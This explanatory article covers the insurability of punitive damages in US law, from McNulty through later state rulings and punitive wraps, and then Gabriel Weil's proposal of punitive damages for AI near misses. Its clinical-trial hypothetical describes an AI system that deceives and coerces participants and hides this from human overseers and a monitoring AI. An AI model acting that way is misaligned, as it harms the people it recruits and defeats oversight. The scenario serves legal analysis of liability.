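# The uninsurability of punitive damages and intentional harm in AI liability proposals

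## Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty (1962) and the rule against insuring punishment

Liability insurance pays damages that a policyholder owes to others, but in the United States it has two old limits. Insurers generally do not pay for harm the policyholder meant to cause, and many states also forbid them to pay punitive damages, the extra money a court awards to punish a wrongdoer. Both limits matter to proposals that would use liability to make AI developers more careful, because some of those proposals rely on punitive damages and others on compulsory insurance. The word "uninsurable" causes confusion here because it has two senses. A harm may be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or the law may forbid insuring a liability, whatever its size. The leading case on the second sense, the Fifth Circuit's *Northwestern National Casualty Company v. McNulty* (1962), concerned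 a punitive award of $20,000.

Insurance excludes deliberate harm under the principle of fortuity, which limits cover to losses that are accidental from the insured's standpoint. New York's statute, *Definitions; doing an insurance business* (New York State Senate), defines an insurance contract partly by tying the insurer's duty to an event "to a substantial extent beyond the control of either party". *What Can't Be Insured* (Pantin, 2023) traces the rule against recovering for one's own misbehaviour to the early eighteenth century, and scholars still argue about its justification. One practical reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. Another, as Baker (1998) points out in *Reconsidering Insurance for Punitive Damages*, is that only people about to hurt somebody would be well advised to buy such insurance, so the insurer's customers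 would all expect to claim.

Standard policies therefore contain an intentional-act exclusion. General liability policies exclude injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". According to *Insuring Fortuity—and Intent* (Knutsen and Stempel, 2022), most courts apply this exclusion only where the policyholder meant both the act and the harm. A trucking company knows that some of its trucks will hit something, and its insurer still pays. If the exclusion applied whenever a policyholder should have known that harm could result, it would remove cover for ordinary negligence, which is what people buy liability insurance for. Car policies have much the same effect because they cover only injury "caused by accident".

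California has put the exclusion into statute. *Section 533* of the California Insurance Code (2023), which dates from 1935, frees the insurer from liability for any loss "caused by the wilful act of the insured", but not for loss caused by the insured's negligence. Courts read the section into every policy and the parties cannot contract around it, according to the California Court of Appeal in *City of Whittier v. Everest National Insurance Company* (2023). An act is wilful if the insured did it to cause damage, or knew that damage was highly probable or substantially certain. Reckless acts remain insurable. For a few inherently harmful acts (child molestation is the standard example), it does not matter whether the insured believed he meant harm.

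Compensatory damages cover the harm the plaintiff suffered. Punitive damages, also called exemplary damages, are added to them for retribution and deterrence. American courts usually reserve them for outrageous conduct, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) describes as gross negligence, reckless indifference to the rights of others, or worse. Compensation already gives careless people a reason to take more care, but on *Baker*'s account it is poor at deterring people who knowingly break a rule. Many victims never sue, so someone who only ever pays compensation may still profit from the violation. *Baker* also gives a moral reason for punitive damages, that people ought to pay more for harm they cause on purpose than for harm they cause by accident.

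The test for punitive damages has begun to loosen. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose "Restatements" of the law influence judges, used to recommend punitive damages only for intent to harm or reckless indifference. Its draft for a new Restatement drops that requirement where the conduct was outrageous, and Hawaii's supreme court has adopted the draft. The ALI Adviser (2026) reported that the institute's members approved the new Restatement as a whole at their annual meeting.

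Under the usual tests, then, recklessness is enough for punitive damages but not for the intentional-act exclusion, so the policy's wording may require the insurer to pay a reckless policyholder's punitive damages. Baker notes that whether the law allows insurance of punitive damages matters only in these cases. Under a public-policy bar, imposed by courts or by statute, such insurance is unenforceable and the insurer doesn't have to pay, whatever the policy says.

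### The crash and the bill

Walter Smith, who lived in Virginia, had a family car policy from Northwestern National Casualty with a $50,000 limit. He was driving drunk in Florida, weaving at eighty miles an hour or more, when he smashed into the back of Edward McNulty's car, leaving McNulty with permanent brain damage. Smith did not stop, and police arrested him twelve miles down the highway, where his car had run out of gas.

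McNulty sued Smith in a Florida court for compensatory and punitive damages, and Northwestern's lawyers defended him. They warned Smith that the award might exceed his cover and said he could hire his own lawyer for the excess but did not have to, as they would be defending the case anyway. They planned to admit liability for compensatory damages and fight only the punitive claim. After the trial, they told Smith it was "about the worst case we have ever had" on liability. They had not told him before the trial that Northwestern would refuse to pay punitive damages. Northwestern also turned down an offer to settle for $35,000.

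The jury awarded $37,500 in compensatory damages and $20,000 in punitive damages. McNulty, with Smith now on his side, then sued Northwestern on the policy in federal court and won a judgment up to its limit. Northwestern appealed the punitive part, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed with the insurer.

| | Northwestern owed | Smith owed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the appeal | $50,000 | $7,500 |
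| After the appeal | $37,500 | $20,000 |

So the appeal made the driver, Smith, responsible for $12,500 that the insurer would otherwise have paid. McNulty's judgment did not change, but he could now collect that $12,500 only if Smith had the money.

### A Virginia contract and a Florida punishment

Northwestern had promised to pay any damages that Smith legally owed for bodily injury, except for injury he caused intentionally. It argued that punitive damages are not damages for bodily injury, and that conduct bad enough to justify them amounts to intentional harm. Judge John Minor Wisdom, writing for the Fifth Circuit, decided neither point. He held that even a policy that expressly covered punitive damages would be void. The ruling therefore reached beyond this one contract, since insurers could not avoid it by rewording their policies.

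The court also had to decide which state's public policy applied. Florida law governed what Smith owed McNulty because the crash happened there, but Virginia law governed whether the insurance was valid because Smith had bought the policy there. No Virginia court had ever ruled on insurance for punitive damages. Wisdom reasoned that the answer depended on the purpose of the damages, so he looked to the law that had imposed them, which was Florida's. In 1882 the Florida Supreme Court had called exemplary damages partly "a recompense to the sufferer". Its later decisions treated them as money beyond compensation, and in 1933 it refused to allow them under the state's wrongful-death statute for that reason. Virginia's courts also saw them as punishment. Wisdom concluded that the public policy of both states ruled out insurance for punitive damages.

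Virginia's legislature later contradicted the last step, which was a prediction about the state's policy. The Code of Virginia's *Public policy regarding punitive damages* (1983) allows people to insure against punitive damages for death or injury through negligence, including "willful and wanton negligence", but not for intentional acts. The legislature added that the section "declares existing policy", which implies that Wisdom's prediction was wrong.

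### Judge Wisdom's argument

Judge Wisdom began with the purpose of each kind of damages. He thought compensatory damages exist more to spare the innocent party the loss than to make the guilty party pay. Insurance does not interfere with that purpose, because the victim receives the money whether the wrongdoer or the insurer pays. Punitive damages are meant to punish the wrongdoer, so it matters a great deal who pays them.

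Wisdom then compared punitive damages with criminal fines. Nobody in the case disputed that insurance against a fine would be void. (Section 533.5 of the California Code, for example, bars insurers from covering criminal fines.) Punitive damages are a civil punishment, so Wisdom thought the same rule should apply. He had some support in a 1941 Connecticut decision, *Tedesco v. Maryland Casualty*. It stopped a driver from recovering from his insurer the double damages that a statute imposed for wilful traffic offences. The Connecticut judges had distinguished a statutory penalty from ordinary punitive damages, but Wisdom saw no difference in principle between a policy made by legislators and one made by judges.

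Critics soon noted a weakness in the comparison between punitive damages and fines. Unlike a fine, which goes to the state, punitive damages go to the victim, who cannot collect them if the defendant is unable to pay. In a note on the case, *Insurance Company Liability For Exemplary Damages*, Miller (1963) argued that punishment is the job of the criminal law and that under the court's rule "it is the injured party who is punished".

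The opinion's main argument is about incentives. Wisdom wrote that someone who can insure himself against punishment "gains a freedom of misconduct". He distinguished this from the old maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong, which Benjamin Cardozo had applied to car insurance in a New York case of 1921. A drunk driver does not profit from a crash. Wisdom was concerned that insurance would stop the penalty from deterring misconduct, which is the moral hazard argument applied to punishment.

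In theory this is hard to fault, and Baker largely accepts it. But Baker doubts that courts need to act on it, because insurers have to worry about moral hazard themselves. By the 1990s ordinary car insurers routinely turned away people with a drunk-driving conviction. The companies that did take them sold policies with low limits, often $25,000 or less per accident, so the drivers most likely to face punitive damages had little cover for them.

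A penalty does not deter an offender who believes his insurer will pay it, whatever a court decides afterwards. Wisdom himself accepted that Smith, like the average policyholder, "had no notion" of the gap in his cover. The rule might deter more once it became known, but Knutsen and Stempel think that the threat of losing cover has little or no practical effect on behaviour, especially in the heat of the moment. Wisdom also pointed to 17,090 road deaths in the first half of 1960 and said that traffic rules and prosecutions had plainly not solved the problem. That figure shows that the problem was large, but it is no evidence that a drunk man drives better because his policy will not pay punitive damages.

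Wisdom next considered who would pay if Smith did not. McNulty had already been compensated. Northwestern had done nothing that called for punishment, and would pass the cost on to its customers, so society would be "punishing itself". Worse, those customers were other drivers, the people Smith had endangered. Lentz (1966), in *Payment of Punitive Damages by Insurance Companies*, called this argument "weak and indefensible" because an insurer is innocent in every claim it pays. Lentz also thought that insured punitive awards were too few to explain rising premiums. Both points seem right, but they do not quite answer Wisdom's argument. Insurance is meant to spread the cost of compensation over many people, but spreading a punishment in the same way leaves nobody punished. This repeats the earlier argument about punishment, and the effect on premium payers adds little to it.

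Wisdom's last argument concerned practical difficulties. Juries may hear about a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages, but not about his insurance. They also make strange awards, such as one dollar of actual damages and $25,000 of punitive damages in a 1941 Missouri case, which Wisdom thought defensible only if the wrongdoer pays. Insurance for punitive damages would also put insurer and insured in conflict. As an example, he cited Northwestern's own conduct in refusing the settlement, keeping quiet about punitive damages, and conceding liability for the actual damages.

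All three look like the conduct of an insurer that does not expect to pay punitive damages, which makes them odd evidence for a ban. Assuming the $35,000 offer would have ended the whole claim, and ignoring legal costs, refusing it under the court's rule cost Northwestern $2,500 (the compensatory award less the offer) and Smith $20,000. Had the policy covered punitive damages, the refusal would have cost Northwestern $15,000 and Smith $7,500, and the insurer would have had a much better reason to settle. Even with that coverage, insurer and insured can still disagree over the part of an award above the policy limit, but the ban increases the conflict.

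Smith and McNulty also argued that Northwestern had lost the right to deny coverage by staying silent for so long. Wisdom called the argument appealing but rejected it, because one party's misconduct cannot create a contract that the law forbids both parties to make. He said the court was "shocked" at the silence. Northwestern had owed Smith a full and timely warning before the trial, and the ruling left Smith and McNulty free to sue over its failure to give one. Wisdom also remarked that insurers could have solved the problem with a small change to their exclusion clause, had they been willing to tell the public about it. Insurers still did not make the change. Baker reports that the industry rejected punitive damages exclusions for its standard primary policies because they would have made the policies harder to sell.

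### Judge Gewin's concurrence

Judge Walter Gewin agreed with the result but disagreed with most of the reasoning. He called "punitive damages" "a chameleon of the law", whose meaning changes from state to state and from jury to jury. Louisiana's courts, for instance, said that they did not award punitive damages, yet for deliberate violations of property rights they awarded money that other states would have called punitive. Gewin thought a rule of public policy should depend on what the defendant did rather than on so loose a label, and that someone who acted willfully, intentionally, maliciously or fraudulently should not be insured.

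According to Miller, most American courts already decided coverage by looking at the defendant's conduct. If he meant the harm, the insurer paid neither compensatory nor punitive damages; if he was only wanton or reckless, it paid both. In 1921 an English court asked whether the driver would be guilty of murder or manslaughter, and left manslaughter insured. Under a test of this sort, Northwestern would have owed either $50,000 or nothing for Smith's driving, not the $37,500 the court arrived at. Gewin did not say on which side of the line Smith's driving fell, so his vote for the split result is a little hard to reconcile with his own test.

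He also doubted that banning insurance for punitive damages would deter drivers who were undeterred by the strict criminal laws in every state. He expected a ban to make matters worse, because insurers worked to educate the public about reckless driving and would do less if they no longer had to pay for the damage. He thought businesses needed protection too, because the difference between wanton conduct and simple negligence is "often a hairline distinction" and nobody can predict how a jury will draw it.

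Gewin thought the majority had ignored the victims. Knutsen (2014), in *Fortuity Victims and the Compensation Gap*, traces much of the inconsistency in this area of law to the two purposes of liability insurance, protecting the policyholder's wealth and compensating the injured. The two judges divide along that line. Wisdom did consider McNulty's interest, but gave it little weight because he thought McNulty had his compensation and the rest was a matter between Smith and the public.

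Both judges were guessing about deterrence. Gewin admitted that there was "no certain measuring stick" for it, and Wisdom offered none. The majority's strongest argument, that insurance undermines punishment, doesn't depend on predicting how drivers will behave. Even Baker, who opposes the bar on insuring punitive damages, concedes that insurance lets a wrongdoer buy his way out of much of the punishment in advance. Anyone who thinks punitive damages exist to punish has a reason to object to that, whether or not the bar makes roads safer.

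### The limits of the holding

The Fifth Circuit kept its holding narrow, although its argument is broad. Judge Wisdom used "punitive damages" to mean damages intended to punish and deter intentional or malicious wrongdoing, or a disregard of others so conscious that a jury could fairly see something criminal in it.

He expressly exempted damages for simple negligence from the rule, even where a state calls them punitive. He had Alabama in mind, where courts treat all wrongful death damages as punitive, even if the defendant was merely careless. Barring insurance for all damages labelled punitive would have left Alabama drivers without cover for ordinary fatal accidents. He also exempted damages under "guest statutes", which let a passenger sue the driver only for something worse than ordinary negligence, unless the driver's conduct would itself have justified punitive damages.

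Many states do not award punitive damages against an employer for an employee's misconduct. Where a state does allow these vicariously assessed damages, Wisdom accepted that the employer could usually insure against them. If the employer took no part in the wrong, the insurance does not help a wrongdoer escape punishment. He compared this coverage to a newspaper's libel insurance. The bar on insurance applies to directly assessed punitive damages, which punish the defendant's own misconduct.

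Wisdom tied the decision to the type of tort, the type of policy and the laws of Florida and Virginia, and in a footnote he set aside state policies based on "absolute liability". Miller read the opinion as resting on the punitive purpose of the award and the criminal character of the act together, and thought that an insurer might still have to pay punitive damages for an act that was wanton but not criminal in character. On that reading, *McNulty* has little bearing on punitive damages awarded without malice or recklessness, which Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes for AI.

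## How US states divide on insuring punitive damages

US insurance law is mostly state law, so the Fifth Circuit could only predict how Florida and Virginia courts would rule on insuring punitive damages. Courts in other states were free to disagree, and Tennessee's did within two years, in a case with very similar facts.

### States that allow coverage

Norman Crutchfield injured Frances Lazenby while driving drunk, and she won $4,000.79 from him, including $1,087 in punitive damages. His insurer paid the compensatory damages but refused to pay the rest, citing *McNulty*. In *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters Ins. Co.* (1964), the Tennessee Supreme Court agreed with Judge Wisdom that punitive damages exist mainly to punish and deter, but still made the insurer pay them. The judges doubted that a bar on insurance would deter drivers whom Tennessee's many criminal penalties had not deterred.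 The insurer had also promised to pay "all sums" that Crutchfield became legally obliged to pay as damages, and the judges thought an average reader would take that to include everything except damages for harm he inflicted on purpose. They also saw only "a fine line" between simple negligence and the kind that justifies punitive damages.

None of these reasons is decisive, but they did not have to be, because the judges would void part of a contract on grounds of public policy only "in a clear case" and did not think the insurer had one. Justice White added in a concurrence that another jury, on identical facts, might have awarded compensatory damages alone. The insurer would then have paid for everything, and the drunk driver would have escaped punishment whether or not the law barred insurance for punitive damages.

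Under the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Southern Farm Bureau Casualty Insurance Company v. Richard A. Daniel* (1969), an insurer may cover punitive damages for an accident but not for a deliberate wrong. The court also decided that punitive damages count as damages for bodily injury, a question Wisdom had left open. It reasoned that a defendant owes both actual and punitive damages because of the injury, since nobody in Arkansas can win punitive damages without first proving actual damages. Justice Fogleman dissented, pointing out that the court had earlier excused the company guaranteeing a sheriff's conduct from paying punitive damages, because their purpose was to punish the wrongdoer.

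The two sides argued the matter most fully in the Oregon Supreme Court's *Harrell v. Travelers Indemnity Co.* (1977). Linnie Ames had driven recklessly after drinking, and a jury awarded $70,000 in compensatory and $25,000 in punitive damages against her. She was covered by a policy of more than seventy pages, issued to a lumber company, that also named her husband. The policy too promised to pay "all sums", and the majority noted that the insurer could easily have excluded punitive damages.

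Justice Tongue, writing for the majority, knew of no evidence that insurance makes reckless conduct more likely or that barring it makes such conduct less likely. He also worried that a bar would affect many people. In Oregon a doctor could owe punitive damages for gross negligence, and a factory owner for knowingly letting smoke drift onto a neighbour's land. Wisdom had feared that the public would pay for the punishment. Tongue replied that an insurer can charge extra for this cover, so that the people who want it pay for it. He thought large companies could pass an uninsured award on to their customers anyway, while the same award might ruin an individual, who could not escape it even through bankruptcy.

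Justice Holman's dissent is hard to answer. Four years earlier, the same court had upheld the same $25,000 award because drunk driving called for "all possible means" of deterrence. Holman argued that if punitive damages deter, insurance must weaken that effect, and if they don't, the court should stop awarding them. The jury had chosen $25,000, "not the amount of an insurance premium", to discourage Ames and others. He also thought that Tongue had misunderstood Wisdom, who had objected that insured punitive damages would punish nobody, and he expected wealthy and well-advised people to buy the insurance while everyone else went without it.

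Holman seems right about the logic of punishment, but the majority did not have to show that insurance is harmless. Anyone asking an Oregon court to void a contract needed an "overpowering" reason, and the insurer lost because there was no evidence about deterrence either way.

### Florida's exception for employers

Section 38.2-227 of the Virginia Code contradicted Wisdom's prediction about that state. The Florida Supreme Court agreed with him in *U.S. Concrete Pipe Co. v. Bould* (1983). Florida does not let people insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, but it lets employers insure against punitive damages assessed vicariously for an employee's misconduct.

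Direct and vicarious liability can be hard to tell apart, as in a case where a truck driver for U.S. Concrete Pipe caused a crash that killed two people and the jury awarded $800,000 in punitive damages. The jurors did not say whether they were punishing the company for its driver's conduct or for its own carelessness in keeping him on. Under Florida law, an employer owed punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if there was "some fault" on the employer's part. The insurer, Hartford, argued that any such fault made the company's liability direct and the award therefore uninsurable.

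The majority disagreed. Mere negligence cannot justify punitive damages in Florida, so a careless employer was still being held liable for its driver's worse misconduct. The insurer also had the burden of proving that the award punished the employer's own wilful or wanton behaviour, and Hartford could not do so from the jury's verdict. That burden matters in practice because juries often do not explain their awards.

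Justice Ehrlich defended the exception in his concurrence in *U.S. Concrete Pipe Co. v. Bould*. He argued that businesses have to delegate, and that few could afford to if one employee's malice might cost them an uninsured punitive award. But he admitted in a footnote that U.S. Concrete was not being punished if its insurer, Hartford, paid, and that only abolishing vicarious punitive damages would remove the contradiction. One of the three dissenters wanted to abolish them, while the other two would have made the company pay the award itself.

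### Texas decides case by case

Roy Bennett died when the brooming machine he operated for a Texas paving company rolled over. His family received workers' compensation, a no-fault scheme that barred them from claiming ordinary damages, so they sued only for punitive damages for gross negligence, which in Texas means going ahead despite actually knowing of an extreme risk. In *Fairfield Insurance Co. v. Stephens Martin Paving, LP* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court allowed insurance for this claim, mainly because the state's insurance department had approved a standard policy that seemed designed to cover it. The Fifth Circuit (2008), which had referred the question to the Texas court, then ruled for the policyholder.

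The Texas judges declined to set a rule for other kinds of policy and told courts to weigh freedom of contract against the purpose of punitive damages. A business has a good argument for coverage when it must pay for an employee's act that management didn't know about. "Extreme circumstances" might justify barring coverage, especially where the conduct was avoidable. The judges also worried that insurance might encourage recklessness.

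Three other members of the Texas Supreme Court joined a concurrence by Justice Hecht that went further. Hecht gave the example of a truck owner who knows that his brakes are failing. If insurance covers his punitive damages, he may keep using the truck because the benefit to his business exceeds the cost of the insurance. This moral hazard argument is more convincing here than in *McNulty* because a business owner deciding whether to repair a truck has time to think about insurance, while a drunk driver probably does not.

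### Counting the states

The Texas Supreme Court also found that by 2008 the legislature or highest court of 45 states had addressed in some way whether punitive damages can be insured, and 25 of those states generally allowed coverage. Five of the 45 had ruled only on uninsured-motorist coverage, which drivers buy in case an uninsured driver hits them. Three of those five allowed it to include punitive damages and two did not.

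More recent counts come from insurance brokers. WTW (2021) found that at least 26 states allow insurance of directly assessed punitive damages. Newfront's *Navigating Punitive Damages*, which is undated but lists a verdict from March 2023, gives the fullest recent breakdown.

| Position | Texas Supreme Court, 2008 | Newfront |
|---|---|---|
| Generally allow coverage | 25 | 26 |
| Allow it only for vicariously assessed awards | 7 | 8 |
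| Bar it | 8 | 11 (includes states with unclear law) |
| Have ruled only on uninsured-motorist cover | 5 | No separate figure |

The totals have barely changed, although people classify some states differently. The Texas judges listed West Virginia among the states that allow coverage, but Porter, in *A Review of the U.S. Punitive Damages Liability Landscape* (2017), lists it among three that seem to prohibit coverage altogether.

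The rules also vary in useful ways within these broad categories. According to the Texas Supreme Court's survey, Hawaii and Montana allow coverage only if the policy expressly includes it, which avoids arguments about "all sums". Nevada allows it unless the policyholder intended to injure someone. In a 1993 North Dakota case involving fraud, the court made the insurer pay the punitive damages but let it recover the money from the policyholder. This answers the objection that a bar on coverage punishes the victim, since the victim gets paid and the wrongdoer still owes the money. However, the insurer bears the risk that the wrongdoer can't pay.

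A count of states may also understate the effect of the bar, because several of the largest states have one. Porter calculated that the roughly twenty states restricting coverage produced about 56% of American economic output in 2010. He also looked at punitive awards in 45 large counties in 2001 and found that only 3% of the money came from states without restrictions. The 3% figure is weaker evidence because Dallas, Dade and Philadelphia counties account for almost four-fifths of the $1.04 billion total, so a few very large verdicts may have determined the result. Nearly half the total also came from states Porter classed as undecided, mostly Texas.

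### When an award against a company is direct

A company can act only through people, so any punitive award against it punishes it for somebody's conduct. Whether the award counts as direct or vicarious depends largely on that person's position in the company.

In 1982 Gerald Ridenour, the general manager of a Kansas electricity cooperative, learned from a boat manufacturer's letter that one of the cooperative's power lines crossed a lake where it could endanger sailboats. He did not move the line or find out how high it was. In 1987 a family's sailboat touched it, killing one family member and injuring another. The jury awarded $1.86 million in actual damages and $75,000 in punitive damages.

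The cooperative paid the $75,000 and tried to recover it from its insurer. A Kansas statute allows insurance for punitive damages that result from the acts of a policyholder's "employees, agents or servants", if the policyholder did not know of them beforehand. Ridenour was an employee, and the trial judge ruled for the cooperative. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Flint Hills Rural Elec. Co-op Ass'n v. Federated Rural Elec. Ins. Corp.* (1997). It held that Ridenour was a managerial agent acting within the scope of his job, so his failure to act was the cooperative's own misconduct. Kansas public policy would void any insurance for that misconduct, whatever the contract said.

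Kansas courts had adopted what lawyers call the "complicity rule", which comes from one of the American Law Institute's Restatements. A company owes punitive damages for an employee's act only in these situations:

- the company or a managerial agent authorised the act;
- the employee was unfit and the company or a managerial agent was reckless in employing him;
- the employee was a manager acting within the scope of his job;
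- the company or a managerial agent later approved the act.

The Kansas Supreme Court treated liability under this rule as direct. The statute's exception therefore seldom helps a company, which will rarely owe punitive damages for a junior employee's act unless someone senior was also involved. The exception matters more in states that hold a company liable for punitive damages when any employee commits the act in the course of the job. There a company can insure against a driver's recklessness even if it cannot insure against its general manager's.

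Courts differ in how they treat managers. The Texas Supreme Court recounts that in 2007 a Texas appeals court allowed a company to insure against punitive damages for defamation by managers, provided that the chief executive, officers and shareholders took no part in it and did not know of it. Under either approach, the company's liability would be hard to call vicarious if top management decided to carry on despite a known danger.

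### A Delaware company with headquarters in California

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco. Delaware allows companies to insure against punitive damages and California does not, so a company in this position needs to know which state's law governs its policy.

California's rule is strict. The California Supreme Court case *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999) arose from a truck crash in Colorado. A company called Solaglas had fitted truck windscreens with silicone, although the manufacturer's manual and industry safety standards required urethane. A windscreen came out in the crash, and the driver was thrown through the gap and left quadriplegic. The driver offered to settle within Solaglas's insurance limits, but its insurer, Transamerica, refused. A Colorado jury then awarded $5.1 million in compensatory damages and $1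 million in punitive damages.

PPG, which had taken over Solaglas's liabilities, argued that Transamerica should pay the $1 million because a reasonable settlement would have prevented the award. The majority accepted that Transamerica's refusal to settle was one cause of PPG's loss. It held that PPG still had to bear the loss because shifting the cost to the insurer would defeat the purpose of punishment, and because both California and Colorado prohibit insurance for punitive damages. The three dissenters thought the decision favoured all insurers over their customers. As in *McNulty*, the bar on coverage gave the insurer less reason to settle.

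Section 533 of California's Insurance Code leaves recklessness insurable, so an insurer may have to pay compensatory damages for a reckless company. But under *PPG*, the insurer cannot pay that company's punitive damages.

Delaware's supreme court held in *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986) that the state's public policy does not prohibit insurance for punitive damages, and the Texas judges listed Delaware as a permissive state. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware court considered a policy covering the directors and officers of Dole Food, a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California. The insurer wanted California law to apply, but the court chose Delaware law and held that it permits insurance even for fraud.

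*Murdock* does not settle the question for every policy. A directors' and officers' policy covers claims about how people run a corporation, and Delaware law governs much of that. But a general liability policy covers injuries to outsiders, so if a company bought one in California and made the dangerous decision there, Delaware's connection to the dispute would be much weaker.

According to Chambers' *Insurance Litigation 2025* (2025), a court usually applies the law the policy names, unless that law conflicts too sharply with the public policy of the state where the court sits. If the policy names no state, many courts used to apply the law of the place where the parties negotiated the policy and the insurer delivered it, much as the Fifth Circuit did in *McNulty*. Most courts now apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, considering the parties,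 the place and nature of the claim, and each state's interest in applying its own law.

Chambers calls this test "very subjective" and warns that even courts in the same state may apply it inconsistently. Whether the insurer or the policyholder pays can therefore depend on where the case is heard. Insurers commonly go to federal court for a ruling on coverage as soon as a dispute arises, so a policyholder who wants Delaware law to apply has a reason to sue in Delaware first.

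### Ways round a bar

Some policies try to settle the matter with a "most favoured jurisdiction" clause. If the law that would normally apply forbids insurance for punitive damages, the clause lets the parties choose the law of another state connected with the case. According to Porter, the usual options are the states where the court awarded the damages, where the underlying acts took place, or where the policyholder is incorporated or has its principal place of business. For a California company incorporated in Delaware, the obvious choice is Delaware.

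Porter doubts that courts should enforce these clauses, because that would defeat the public policy behind the bar on insuring punitive damages. He is general counsel of Chubb Bermuda, which sells a competing product, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But Newfront, a broker that describes both products to its clients, also warns that the clauses are untested.

The competing product is the "punitive wrap", a separate policy that an insurer outside the United States, typically in Bermuda, sells alongside the company's American policy. The wrap pays punitive damages when the American policy covers the loss but the law forbids the American insurer to pay them. Sellers say American public-policy bars do not apply to the wrap because the sale takes place entirely offshore. Newfront puts the price at 10–15% of the wrapped layer, presumably meaning that layer's premium. Both the price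 and the legal assurance come from firms that sell or arrange wraps.

Wraps weaken the bar mainly for companies that have brokers and can afford the extra premium, since a driver like Walter Smith is not going to buy one. Holman had objected in Oregon that allowing insurance would put rich and well-informed people "above the law of punitive damages". A bar that companies can avoid by buying a policy in Bermuda has much the same effect.

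Wraps pay only after a final judgment at trial, according to Porter, and usually do not cover legal costs. A wrap also does not cover deliberate harm that the American policy excludes, because it applies only if that policy covers the underlying loss. The two policies share a limit, so compensation paid under the American policy reduces what the wrap can pay. With a shared limit of $10 million, a $9 million compensatory award would leave only $1 million for punitive damages. A wrap may therefore cover liability that the law forbids insuring, but it does not increase the total money available when the harm is too large to insure.

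## Gabriel Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Compensatory damages give a company a reason to be careful only if it expects to pay them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this incentive fails for the worst harms AI might cause. An award for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance while leaving most of the harm uncompensated, and a bad enough disaster might leave no working court to make an award. Weil calls such harms uninsurable, meaning too large to insure, which is a separate issue from whether the law forbids insuring them.

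Weil's solution is to make developers pay for the risk earlier, when a near miss reveals it. If an AI system causes minor harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay compensation for the minor harm and punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. Weil proposed this in a law review draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and was due to present it again in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

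Under existing law the plaintiffs would have to prove malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. He thinks even negligence will be hard to prove, because a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. He would therefore also apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, as the law already does for abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of someone whose dynamite showers a passer-by with rubble.

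### The clinical trial and the formula

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill and they sue. Weil argues that the developer was lucky the misbehavior wasn't on a much larger scale, because it presumably thought the system was safe and could not have known that the misbehavior would be this limited.

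Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

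S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that would be too large to compensate ($2 billion in the example).
- CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages ($100,000).
- CT is the total expected harm that the defendant could compensate ($10 million).
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
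- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the harms that the defendant could compensate.

The first fraction divides the punitive damages among the plaintiffs in proportion to their injuries. The second gives more to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely connected with the catastrophic risk, and it is set to 1 in the example. A developer that made small accidents rarer without making a catastrophe less likely would pay less in compensation, but no less in punitive damages unless it eliminated the small accidents altogether.

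The size of the award depends heavily on how CT is defined. Suppose the system had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring the trial participants, while N was still $2 billion. The compensable harm expected in advance is then $1 million, and the formula gives a total award of $20 billion. The developer would pay that one time in ten, or $2 billion on average, which is the right amount. But if CT is the $10 million of harm that actually happened, the award is $2 billion and the average payment is only $200 million. Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. That estimate undercharges developers unless a near miss is almost certain, while using expected harm can produce awards that nobody could pay.

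### Where "too large to insure" begins

On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said he understood current insurance policies to cover at most around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly a thousand deaths. Weil's law review draft uses a much higher threshold of $1 trillion.

Weil would have courts start with a low threshold and let defendants raise it by proving that they can insure more. If a developer shows that it can buy a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages deal with harms up to $100 billion, and only larger harms count towards N. If public policy bars insurance for punitive damages, developers would have an extra reason to raise the threshold, because doing so moves risk into compensatory damages, which they can generally insure unless they meant the harm.

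Even $10 billion of cover currently looks optimistic for AI. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) write that the market cannot currently provide liability insurance for extreme AI catastrophes, because insurers have no stable record of past losses and a disaster could exceed any single insurer's capital. They propose catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but lose them their money if a defined disaster happens. They estimate that five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350–500 million of cover at first, and that the market might grow to $3–5 billion within years.

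A punitive award could also be too large to insure. Another of Weil's examples is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion, even without counting future generations.

Weil admits that existing law, read literally, would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Almost no state awards damages for what a dead person's life was worth to that person, and no relatives would be left to claim for their own losses. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would reach that result, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

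### Who pays the $2 billion?

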